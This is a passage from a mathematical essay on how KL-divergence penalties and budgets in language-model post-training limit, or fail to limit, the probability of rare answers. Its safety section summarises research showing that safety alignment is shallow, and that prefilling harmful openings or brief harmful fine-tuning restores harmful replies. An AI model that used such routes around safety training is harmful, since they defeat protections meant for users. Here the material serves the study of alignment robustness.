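Equivalently, the log-odds rise by $\log(m_S/m_{\text{rest}})$. The averages $m_S$ and $m_{\text{rest}}$ depend heavily on the highest rewards, so a few answers can determine whether a class gains or loses probability. Suppose 1% of the answers in a class earn 2, the rest of the class earns 0, and everything outside it earns 0.5. The class has a much lower average reward and loses probability at $\lambda=1$, but it gains probability below about $\lambda=0.35$. A developer who checked only average rewards, or only a run with a strong penalty, would wrongly expect the class to lose probability under a weak penalty too.

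Shapira and colleagues also observe that the factor $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ is close to zero when the reference policy is confident, and conclude that confidence effectively eliminates the amplification. Their conclusion holds only while $\lambda$ is well above the threshold. For the one-in-a-million option, the factor is about a millionth in every row of the table, but the option still becomes nearly certain in some rows because $e^{R/\lambda}$ is large enough to offset it.

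### Why a fixed coefficient controls the budget poorly

A training run normally uses one $\lambda$ for all prompts, but the threshold depends on how rare the best-rewarded option is on each prompt and how far its reward exceeds the others. With $R=1$ and $\lambda=0.087$, the one-in-a-million option had a probability of 9% at a divergence of 0.95 nats. If the option's reference probability is instead one in 10 million, the optimal policy chooses it 1% of the time, at 0.10 nats. If it is one in 100,000, the optimal policy chooses it half the time, at 5.1 nats. Doubling the reward of the one-in-a-million option to 2 has a larger effect, making it practically certain at 13.8 nats.

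Errors in estimating $\varepsilon$ therefore matter far more under a penalty than under a cap. While the option remains uncommon, its optimal probability is proportional to $\varepsilon$, at roughly $\varepsilon e^{R/\lambda}$. A tenfold error in $\varepsilon$ barely changes the probability that the one-nat cap allows, but under a penalty it can change the option's probability from 9% to 50%.

A separate cap on each prompt fixes the divergence instead of the coefficient, and the effective $\lambda$ takes whatever value uses up the cap. For the one-in-a-million option and a cap of one nat, $\lambda=R/11.56$. If the reward doubles, the effective coefficient also doubles and the option's probability stays at 9.5%, so a reward model that wildly overrates the option can't raise its probability further.

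However, a cap lets the policy move just as far for a trivial gain. If the option's reward were 0.01 instead of 1, the capped optimum would still use the full nat and raise the option's probability to 9.5%, adding less than 0.001 to the average reward. The penalised optimum at $\lambda=0.087$ would make the option only about 12% more likely than before, leaving its probability near one in a million.

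Ziegler and colleagues' controller, which adjusts $\lambda$ toward a target divergence, lies between the two. It has a delicate job near the threshold. For the one-in-a-million option, a single step of 2% in $\lambda$ there moves the optimum's divergence by about a nat. (A trained policy takes many updates to follow its optimum, which softens this.)

Another approach is to let the coefficient vary with the prompt. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, study training for pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For rewards of 0 or 1, they prove that the optimum is the ordinary tilted policy with $\lambda$ replaced by

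$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\lambda}{k(1-p)^{k-1}},$$

where $p$ is the optimum's own probability of success on that prompt. While success is rare, this is about $\lambda/k$, a weaker penalty. As success becomes common, the penalty grows, because a second correct attempt adds nothing to pass@k.

This makes the probability of the rare option change more gradually with $\lambda$. With $k=4$ and the one-in-a-million option, solving the method's equation for $p$ gives 34% at $\lambda=1.2\lambda^*$ and 42% at $0.8\lambda^*$, whereas ordinary training gave 9% and 97%. The divergence rises from 4.1 to 5.1 nats over the same range. At $1.2\lambda^*$, where the reward is weaker relative to the penalty, the method makes the rare option much more likely than ordinary training does.

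Matrenok and colleagues tried the idea on two models of 4 and 7 billion parameters, training them on competition mathematics and testing them on problems from AIME 2026, a harder contest. Compared with ordinary training, training with $k$ above 1 usually improved single-attempt performance less but produced better results when the model had many attempts. They caution that success over many attempts doesn't prove a model has found new ways of reasoning.

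### When success is very rare or absent

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the penalised optimum in *SAGE*, a paper about long chains of reasoning that earn a reward only at the end. One of their test cases is the Andrews-Curtis problem, in which a solver must simplify the description of a mathematical group through a long series of moves. Almost any move is allowed at each step, but very few sequences reach the goal.

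Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and the reference policy earns a positive reward with probability $\varepsilon$. Their theorem limits the total variation distance between the optimum and the reference:

$$D_{\text{TV}}(\pi_\lambda,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\left(e^{R_{\max}/\lambda}-1\right)\varepsilon.$$

No reward is negative, so $Z\ge1$, and dividing by $Z$ cannot raise the probability of an unrewarded answer. Only rewarded answers can gain probability, and each becomes at most $e^{R_{\max}/\lambda}$ times as likely, so together they gain at most $(e^{R_{\max}/\lambda}-1)\varepsilon$. The total variation distance equals the total probability gained, so it has the same upper bound.

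In the single-option example, the bound is nearly exact above the threshold $\lambda^*$. At $1.2\lambda^*$, it allows a change of 10 percentage points, and the true change is 9.1 points. At $\lambda^*$, it allows a change of 100 points, so it gives no useful limit at or below that value.

Zeng and colleagues see the theorem as a problem, because the reward can change the policy only slightly when successes are rare. For a team worried about a rare harmful answer, the same inequality is reassuring, and its bound shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, which no bound based on the KL budget alone can do. However, both readings hold only when $\lambda$ is large compared with $R_{\max}/\log(1/\varepsilon)$. GX-Chen and colleagues describe $\lambda=0.001$ as a commonly used value. With that value and a maximum reward of 1, the reference probability $\varepsilon$ would have to be far below $e^{-1000}$,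 or about $10^{-434}$.

At such settings, the more likely obstacle is sampling, since the penalty can't be what keeps a rare proof rare. A training algorithm learns from the answers it draws, so if it never draws a correct proof, it never receives the reward that the formula for the optimum assumes. Zeng and colleagues also note that when no sampled answer earns a reward, only the penalty remains in the update. But failing to sample an answer doesn't limit its probability, and a run that happens to find the answer once can start to reinforce it.

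Matrenok and colleagues treat the two extreme cases separately. If the reference policy has no chance of success on a prompt, every policy that could succeed has infinite divergence from it, so the reference policy is optimal. If the reference policy always succeeds, it is also optimal, because moving away from it would add a penalty without increasing the reward.

The first case is easy to confuse with a tiny but positive $\varepsilon$. Their method estimates success rates from a fixed bank of reference answers for each prompt, and a bank of a thousand answers would almost always contain no successes if the true rate were one in a million. But for any positive $\varepsilon$, a low enough $\lambda$ makes success nearly certain at the optimum.

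### Equal rewards and mode collapse

So far, only the rare option has earned the highest reward. Suppose instead that the reference policy finds one correct proof 10% of the time and a different correct proof once in a million tries, and a checker gives both a reward of 1. Tilting multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the common proof stays 100,000 times as likely as the rare one. As $\lambda$ falls, wrong answers disappear, but the rare proof's probability never exceeds about one in 100,000. If it were the only correct proof, its probability would pass one half as $\lambda$ fell below 0.072.

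This is half of the argument in GX-Chen and colleagues' paper. The other half concerns unequal rewards. At $\lambda=0.001$, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes an answer $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as likely as one that was equally probable under the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that mode collapse, the loss of variety often seen after reinforcement learning, results from solving the stated problem correctly, so better optimisation would not fix it.

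*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-regularised optimum gives every answer a positive probability if the reference does. Its conclusion that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse appears to contradict the result above, but the disagreement is mostly about what "mode collapse" means, because a probability of $10^{-43}$ is still positive.

In their main language-model test of equal rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to produce a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0. Across several penalty coefficients and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers. In most, that number was 1, which the starting model favoured.

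The formula for the optimum doesn't quite explain this result. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it neither drives the less common number to zero nor favours 2 in a run that started with a preference for 1. A better explanation is that collapsing to one number lowers the objective very little. If the reference split its correct answers evenly, a policy that always output 1 would fall short of the optimum by $\lambda\log2$. That is 0.0007 at $\lambda=0.001$ and 0.02 at $\lambda=0.03$, the largest coefficient in the paper's plot of these runs, compared with a reward of 1. Noise in training could easily outweigh a difference of that size.

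*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an account closer to this. It attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximising average reward, with the KL term only opposing that pressure, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to a small coefficient combined with a model that cannot represent the ideal target, which is the reference policy restricted to correct answers. The paper predicts, qualitatively, that training then drifts to a few correct answers that are easy to memorise. This is plausible for long proofs, but presumably not for the choice between 1 and 2, which a language model can easily represent.

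GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the reward. Among the sampled answers that score above some threshold, their method picks the one the reference likes best, $z$, and gives every other good answer $y$ the reward

$$r(z)+\lambda\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The added term cancels the effect of the reference policy's unequal probabilities for good answers, so all good answers become equally likely at the optimum. For the rare proof, the term is $11.5\lambda$, which is only 0.115 at $\lambda=0.01$. In the integer task, many runs with this term produced 1s and 2s about equally often.

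The evidence from open-ended writing is weaker. On a set of creative prompts, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 4.14 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.88 for a comparable standard method and 4.01 before training, with standard errors of about 0.24. Its score from a reward model not used in training rose more clearly, from 1.28 to 1.45, with standard errors near 0.1. The added reward is largest for the rarest answers above the threshold, so the method depends heavily on the reward model's accuracy on answers that were rare in its training data.

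## What the budget is counted over: prompts, tokens, classes of answers and training rounds

So far, a budget of one nat has meant one nat on a single prompt, counted over whole answers and measured from a fixed reference policy. The KL figure from a training run may differ on each of these points, and some of these differences remove the cap of a few percent on a rare option's probability.

### Averages over prompts

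Most training limits the average divergence over prompts. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) writes the standard objective this way, and *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) notes that researchers also report the average over a set of prompts. A policy can satisfy such a limit by barely changing on most prompts and changing a lot on a few.

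If an answer has reference probability $10^{-20}$ on every prompt, making it certain on one prompt requires 46.05 nats, so making it certain on 1% of prompts adds 0.46 nats to the average. A policy with an average budget of one nat could do this and have more than half the budget left. If the limit were one nat on each prompt, the answer's probability could not exceed 2.4% on any of them.

An average budget does still cap the average probability. The binary KL is convex, so its average over prompts is at least the binary KL between the average probabilities:

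$$\tau \ge \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{kl}(p_x\,\|\,\varepsilon_x)\big] \ge \mathrm{kl}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar\varepsilon).$$

In the example, the answer's probability averaged over all prompts therefore can't exceed 2.4% either. But the average budget barely limits how that probability is distributed across prompts. If a type of prompt makes up a share $w$ of the training mix, the divergence on those prompts can average $\tau/w$. With a budget of one nat overall, if prompts about weapons make up 1% of the mix, the policy could diverge by 100 nats on each of them, enough to make certain any answer with a reference probability above about $4\times10^{-44}$. The average budget doesn't constrain the policy at all on prompts outside the mix.

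Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no function of the average can bound the worst case. Their proof takes a context that occurs with probability $p$, with a divergence of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. As $p$ shrinks, the average goes to zero and the maximum stays at 1. (They put the older policy first in the divergence, but the argument works in either order.)

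At the optimum under an average cap, the same $\lambda$ applies to every prompt, so the policy moves furthest from the reference on prompts where a nat of divergence gains the most reward. Developers often want this uneven spread. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, compares a trained model with its base model and finds high divergence throughout the answer on safety prompts and very little on general ones. A single average over both kinds of prompt would not show this difference.

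*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) uses Ziegler and colleagues' controller to hold a 7-billion-parameter model at a KL divergence of 0.1 nats. If that figure is a mean over prompts, as is usual, even this small target would allow an answer with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy to become certain on 0.7% of prompts.

### Adding up the tokens

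An answer's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. Averaging over answers from the new policy gives the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Each term compares the two models' next-token distributions after the same opening.

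A per-token drift shows how probable a rare answer can become only when multiplied by the answer's length. A drift of 0.02 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 500 tokens, which would allow a one-in-a-million answer to reach 76%. Over a 5,000-token chain of reasoning, it comes to 100 nats.

*FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, uses the per-token mean because a sum or a maximum would grow with the length of the run. It discards a sampled run if the model's probabilities for the run's tokens have moved too far, on average, since the model generated it. This is a sensible way to choose training samples, but the total divergence it permits grows in proportion to length, and the total limits the probability of a rare option. The method also merges each next-token distribution into two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else, before comparing. It therefore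 measures a lower bound on the full divergence, and a run can pass even if its full mean is above the threshold.

The divergence can also be concentrated in a single token. Suppose every harmful answer to some prompt begins with "Sure", no other answer does, and the reference policy begins that way one time in a million. A new policy could raise the probability of "Sure" to one half and leave every later next-token distribution alone. This requires 6.2 nats, all at the first token. No smaller divergence could make harmful answers that common, because this policy preserves the relative probabilities among the harmful answers and among the other answers. Averaged over 500 tokens, the divergence is 0.012 nats per token.

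### Safety training and the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard evidence that training can work this way. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the 330 harmful requests in a benchmark. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. So if a model can already continue a refusal, training needs to do little more than make it more likely to start one.

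Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their counterparts without safety training at each token of harmful answers written by another model. The next-token distributions differed far more over the first few tokens than later, and they concluded that safety training uses most of its KL "budget" on those tokens.

The chain rule for KL divergence weights the divergence after each opening by how often the new policy writes that opening. A safety-trained model almost never writes the opening of a harmful answer, so differences between it and the reference model after such an opening add almost nothing to the total. A KL budget therefore doesn't prevent safety training from changing the model's behavior deeper into the answer, and a large divergence isn't evidence that it has.

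A cap calculated for the prompt alone doesn't apply when someone other than the model writes the opening of the answer. The relevant $\varepsilon$ is then the reference's probability of a harmful answer given that opening, which may be large. As Qi and colleagues supplied more tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama model on 100 harmful examples. Six gradient steps raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. This time they measured divergence along the fine-tuned model's own answers, as the chain rule requires, and it was again greatest over the first few tokens.

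Qi's team pointed to the training data to explain why safety training mainly changes the early tokens. People don't naturally write examples that begin a harmful answer and then refuse, and reinforcement learning scores only the answers that the model generates, which soon all begin with a refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on gradients. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it confidently, so training has little to correct in the later tokens. Their theorem assumes that the base model becomes nearly certain of each next token. In the two Llama models they measured, the average probability rose sharply after the opening but settled at a level they describe as around 0.5, so they treat the measurements as support for a softer version of the theorem.

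Later work suggests that the concentration depends on the training method. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found the largest differences between base and aligned models in roughly the first ten tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which introduces safety examples in stages, reports effects that extend much further into the answer. At positions 20 to 100 of unsafe answers, its method lowered the average log-probability per token by 9.0 relative to the untrained model, compared with 3.3 for ordinary training. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model learns to assess the conversation before it answers, and the divergence between the trained and untrained versions peaks near the token that states the decision, which a monitor that checked only the opening words would miss.

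Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems also changes a model unevenly across tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. More than 83% of token positions had near-zero divergence from the base model in one version, and more than 98% did in the other, which was more tightly constrained. The average divergence was largest near the start of the answer and rose slightly again near the end. The team used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which can't exceed $\log 2$ at any position, so its values don't add up to a KL budget.

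The team also swapped tokens between models. They had the base model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, but used the more constrained trained model's token wherever the two models diverged strongly. Changing about 38 tokens per answer, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions removed the gain. The replacement tokens mostly looked reasonable to a human reader, but they changed how the rest of the solution developed.

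### Choosing the class of answers

The same experiment shows how misleading the probability of a single text can be. Suppose the base model gave each of the 38 changed tokens a probability of 0.3. That exact combination would have a probability of about $10^{-20}$, and making it certain would require 46 nats. But any correct solution would do. The base model already solved 8.2% of the problems, and if that rate were the same for every problem, raising it to 25% would require as little as 0.13 nats.

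A cap on the probability of one exact text is correct but nearly useless. If the reference gives each token of a 200-token reply probability one half, a budget of 10 nats caps the probability of that reply at 7.4%. But if replies that make the same point in any wording have a total probability of one in a thousand under the reference, 10 nats is more than enough to make such a reply certain. The $\varepsilon$ in the bound must therefore be the reference probability of the whole class of replies that make the point.

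A cap on an answer that can be worded in many ways should be calculated for all the wordings together, because their separate caps can add up to more than 100%. Suppose the shop's chatbot could promise a refund in a thousand ways, each with a reference probability of one in a million. Under a one-nat budget, any single wording can reach 9.5%, so the thousand caps add up to 9,500%. Treating the promise as one class with reference probability $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$ gives a cap of 22.1%.

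The total probability of a class of answers is easy to compute when the class is defined by how its answers begin. The probability of all answers that begin with "I cannot" is the product of those tokens' probabilities, because the probabilities of all possible continuations sum to one. Amini and colleagues call this the prefix probability. Most behaviours that worry developers have no fixed opening, so a team has to sample answers from the reference policy and count how many belong to the class.

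If a team draws 10,000 answers to a prompt and none shows the behaviour, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.03%. At that value, a one-nat budget still allows the behaviour a probability of up to 18%. The team might reasonably believe the behaviour is far rarer, but the sample alone can't establish that.

### Resetting the reference between rounds

Some developers train in rounds and make the latest policy the new reference after each one. A separate budget for each round then limits how far the policy can move in that round, but not how far it can move from where training began.

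The table assumes an option that starts with a probability of one in a million and a KL budget of one nat per round. It gives the highest probability the option can reach after each round and the resulting divergence from the original reference.

| Round | Highest probability | KL divergence from the original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 68% | 8.7 |
| 3 | 100% | 13.8 |

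The third round needs only 0.39 of its 1 nat to go from 68% to certainty. The three rounds together use 2.4 nats, whereas a single budget measured from the original reference would have to allow 13.8. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the sum of the steps doesn't limit the total divergence from the original reference. The first round makes the option common, so the second round's divergence is measured from a reference under which the option is no longer rare.

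Smaller steps make the sum of the per-round divergences even less informative. With 0.01 nats per round, the option's probability reaches one half after about 12 rounds and one after 23, for a total of about 0.2 nats. The divergence of a small step grows roughly with the square of the change, so dividing a change into many steps reduces the sum. Almost any final policy is therefore possible even if no round moved the model by more than 0.01 nats.

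Training would follow this path only if every round's reward favoured the same option, but the drift does occur. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) found that divergence from the starting model levelled off under a fixed reference but kept rising when the constraint followed the policy.

*FlashREINFORCE* and the method of Li and colleagues also use this kind of moving limit. They compare the model with the recent copy of itself that generated the training samples. This helps keep updates stable, but without a separate penalty or cap it doesn't keep the model near its original reference.

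### Estimating the divergence from samples

Programmers call the usual estimate, a plain average of the log ratios of sampled answers, K1. It is correct on average but noisy, and it can come out negative even though the true divergence can't. A common alternative, K3, averages

$$\rho-1-\log\rho,\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)},$$

which is never negative. The added term $\rho-1$ averages to zero if the new policy gives some probability to everything the reference does.

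Amini and colleagues tested both estimators on a version of GPT-2 trained to write positive film reviews, with 512 prompts and 4,000 answers per prompt. The plain average gave 6.76 nats. K3 gave 6.28, and its single-sample estimates had a standard deviation of 2.54, compared with 0.16 for the plain average. They trace K3's problems to occasional negative reviews, which were fairly likely under the reference but very unlikely under the new policy. For those reviews, $\rho$ is enormous, and they attribute K3's low average to numerical instability in computing it.

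The plain average has a different weakness, which matters more for rare options. Suppose the new policy gives an answer with reference probability $10^{-20}$ once in a thousand tries. Its log ratio is 39, so it contributes 0.039 nats to the divergence. A sample of 100 answers misses it 90% of the time, and the estimate then omits its contribution. If the sample contains it once, the estimate jumps by 0.39, ten times too much. Discarding that jump as an outlier removes the sample's only evidence of the rare answer.

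Amini's team proposed a better estimator. At every position in a sampled answer, it computes the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions, including tokens that weren't sampled. It also gave 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.11. If a rare option begins with a distinctive token, this estimator detects a change in its probability from any sample. It can still miss an option that branches off after an opening the policy seldom generates.

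No estimator can detect a change on prompts that nobody tested. A behaviour confined to one prompt in a thousand is absent from 77% of random batches of 256 prompts. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) derives error bounds which imply that, if every sampled answer takes the same resources, the best use of a fixed number of answers is one per prompt. This helps to find unusual prompts, but to find a rare answer on a known prompt, a team would want to sample many answers to that prompt.

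Training code can also estimate the divergence accurately without penalising it. Shah and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics with the K1 or K3 estimator, placed either in the reward or directly in the loss. Only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it doesn't systematically pull the model towards the reference, and some of those runs became unstable. K3 in the reward led to collapse.

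Training was stable with the K3 estimator in the loss, where popular algorithms such as GRPO put it. But its average gradient at each sampled position is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. This is the reverse of the usual order, and it penalises an increase in a rare token far less. So the formulas for the penalised optimum don't describe what such code optimises, even if it logs the usual divergence.

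### Clipping the log ratio

Because rare answers make the estimates noisy, some training code clips each log ratio to a range from $-c$ to $c$. Tang and colleagues show that clipping tightens their bound on sampling error by narrowing the range of each sample's penalty, but that it also changes the objective by up to $\lambda$ times the average amount clipped off. More data does not remove that second error.

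The recommended $c$ balances the two errors, so that the fraction of clipped samples matches a target that falls as the number of samples rises. With 10,000 prompts, four answers per prompt and 95% confidence, the rule clips about the most extreme 4.4% of log ratios. This is reasonable for overall accuracy, but the clipped samples could include every instance of an option that the new policy gives 1% of the time.

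The answer with reference probability $10^{-20}$ that became certain on 1% of prompts added 0.46 nats to the average. With clipping at $c=10$, it adds only 0.10 to the estimate. Clipping changes the training objective even more. If the option has reward $R$ and everything else has reward 0, a policy that always gives the option scores $R-\lambda c$ once $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ exceeds $c$, while the reference scores about 0. Always giving the option therefore beats staying at the reference whenever $\lambda<R/c$, however rare the option was. With $R=1$ and $c=10$, the threshold is $\lambda<0.1$. Without clipping, $\lambda$ would have to be below about 0.022 for this answer, and lower still for a rarer one.

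## Other limits on distance and what they allow rare options

Clipping changes what the penalty does, even though it is still labeled KL in the code. Developers can also choose a different measure of distance, and for a rare option that choice can matter more than the size of the budget. A budget of one nat of KL divergence lets an answer with a reference probability of one in a million reach a probability of 9.5%. Other limits that look about as strict allow maximum probabilities ranging from less than three in a million to 63%.

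### Caps under four limits

Let $d(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the density ratio, the factor by which training has multiplied an answer's probability. KL divergence averages $\log d$ over answers from the new policy. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(d-1)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[d]-1.$$

Merging answers into two groups can't raise this divergence either. For an option with reference probability $\varepsilon$ and new probability $p$, the merged version is $(p-\varepsilon)^2/(\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon))$, so a limit of $c$ gives

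$$p\le\varepsilon+\sqrt{c\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $c=1$, the one-in-a-million answer can reach about 0.1%. Half of the merged expression is the quadratic approximation that badly understated the KL cap, but the quadratic form is exact for this distance.

A cap on the density ratio gives an even simpler bound. If no answer may become more than $t$ times as likely as under the reference policy, no class of answers can either, so $p\le t\varepsilon$.

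Putting the reference first in the KL divergence works the other way. The merged divergence is

$$\mathrm{kl}(\varepsilon\,\|\,p)=\varepsilon\log\frac{\varepsilon}{p}+(1-\varepsilon)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p},$$

and for tiny $\varepsilon$ it is almost exactly $-\log(1-p)$. A budget of $\tau$ therefore allows $p$ to reach about $1-e^{-\tau}$, however rare the option was.

| Limit | Cap on p | ε = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 10⁻¹² |
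|---|---|---|---|
| KL, reference first, 1 nat | about 1 − 1/e | 63% | 63% |
| KL, new policy first, 1 nat | solve kl(p‖ε) = 1 | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1 | ε + √(ε(1−ε)) | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Density ratio of at most e | eε | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² |

Comparing the limits requires a common standard, because one nat and a chi-squared divergence of one measure different things. The one-nat policy from the earlier example makes every answer it keeps $e$ times as likely and drops the rest. Its chi-squared divergence is $e-1=1.72$ and its largest density ratio is $e$. If each limit is just loose enough to admit this policy, the chi-squared cap for the one-in-a-million answer rises only to 0.13% and the other two caps don't change, so most of the gap between the caps is not due to mismatched budgets.

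(The reversed KL divergence of that policy is infinite, because it drops answers.)

The stricter limits are even harder to check from samples than a KL budget. If a policy gives the one-in-a-million answer 0.1% of the time and otherwise matches the reference, its chi-squared divergence is about 1. Nearly all of that divergence comes from this one answer, which a sample of 100 will usually miss.

### From KL to a ratio cap

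These limits, apart from the reversed KL, belong to one family. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, uses the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$, which for policies is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_y\pi(y)^\alpha\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}=\log\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[d^{\,\alpha-1}\big]\Big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

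The second form is the log of a power mean of the density ratio. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the power mean becomes the geometric mean, and its log is the KL divergence. At $\alpha=2$ it is the ordinary mean, so $D_2=\log(1+\chi^2)$. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it becomes the largest ratio, so a budget of $\tau$ caps the ratio at $e^\tau$.

For orders above 1, dropping the term for all other answers gives a cap that needs no solving:

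$$p\le(\varepsilon e^{\tau})^{1-1/\alpha}.$$

A rarer option now gets a smaller cap by a power of its rarity, where KL gives only a logarithm. The exact caps at one nat and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ fall quickly:

| Order α | 1 (KL) | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 | 10 | ∞ (ratio cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on p | 9.5% | 5.6% | 0.76% | 0.13% | 0.001% | 0.0003% |

Power means increase with their order, so a policy within $\tau$ nats at any order above 1 is also within $\tau$ nats of KL divergence. The reverse does not hold, so a developer can't infer a chi-squared or ratio limit from KL divergence alone.

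### Putting the reference first

Papers on reasoning often call the usual order "reverse KL" and the order with the reference first "forward KL". Some recommend forward KL because it lets rare answers become more likely. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) criticizes the usual penalty much as Zeng and colleagues do, and combines forward KL with a reference policy reweighted by reward.

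The penalised optimum shows how large the difference is. With the reference first, maximising average reward minus $\lambda$ times the divergence gives

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\lambda\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\mu-r(y)},$$

where the constant $\mu$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a very rare option earns $R$ and everything else earns 0. If $\lambda$ is well above $R$, the option stays rare. If $\lambda$ is below $R$, its probability is about $1-\lambda/R$. The threshold is $R$ itself, where ordinary KL had $R/\log(1/\varepsilon)$. At $R=1$ and $\lambda=0.145$, the one-in-a-million option gets 86% of the probability under forward KL and 0.1% under ordinary KL.

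Forward KL does limit how much probability common answers can lose. With one nat of it, the shop's chatbot must still ask for the order number at least 1.4% of the time. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports a similar effect in reasoning training, where the usual penalty produced one style of solution and forward KL produced several. It also found that the usual penalty did worse on problems outside the training domain. These results support using forward KL to preserve variety, but they give little reason to trust it to keep a harmful answer rare.

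### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy generates $n$ answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This defines a new policy without changing any weights, and the new policy's divergence from the reference has a simple bound.

Suppose no two answers tie. Give each answer a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, the share of the reference's probability that scores below it. For the best of $n$ draws to have rank $u$, one draw must land there and the other $n-1$ must fall below, so the density ratio is $nu^{n-1}$. If there are so many answers that the ranks are effectively continuous,

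$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Earlier work, including Stiennon and colleagues', treated this formula as always exact. Mroueh credits Beirami and co-authors with showing that it is in general an upper bound, and extends their proof to rewards that give different answers the same score. For example, if the shop's chatbot picks the best of 100 answers, it promises a refund 63% of the time, and its divergence is 2.6 nats, while the formula gives 3.6.

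The largest density ratio is $n$, reached at $u=1$. The limit on rare options can also be shown without ranks, because a rare option can win only if it appears among the $n$ draws, which has probability at most $n\varepsilon$. With $n=100$, the one-in-a-million answer appears at most 0.01% of the time, even if the reward model scores it very highly. A KL ball of 3.6 nats contains policies that give the same answer 31% of the time. Two policies with equal KL divergence can therefore differ by a factor of 3,000 in how often they give a rare answer.

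Under Mroueh's bounds for the other divergences, the same policy can look close to the reference or far from it, depending on the measure. For best-of-$n$ with $n=100$, the chi-squared divergence is at most 49, and the KL divergence with the reference as the first argument is at most 94 nats. The KL bound is so large because best-of-100 almost never returns an answer from the lower half of the ranking.

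Another of Mroueh's results seems to contradict the factor of 3,000 but is compatible with it. For rewards between $-M$ and $M$, the result bounds the divergence between best-of-n and the optimal policy with a KL budget of $\log n$. The bound includes a factor of $1/\sqrt n$, but also a factor of about $e^{2M/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient that the capped optimum implies. For the one-in-a-million option, with $n=100$ and rewards from $-1/2$ to $1/2$, the bound is about a million nats. The theorem therefore allows the two policies to behave very differently on rare options at ordinary values of $n$.

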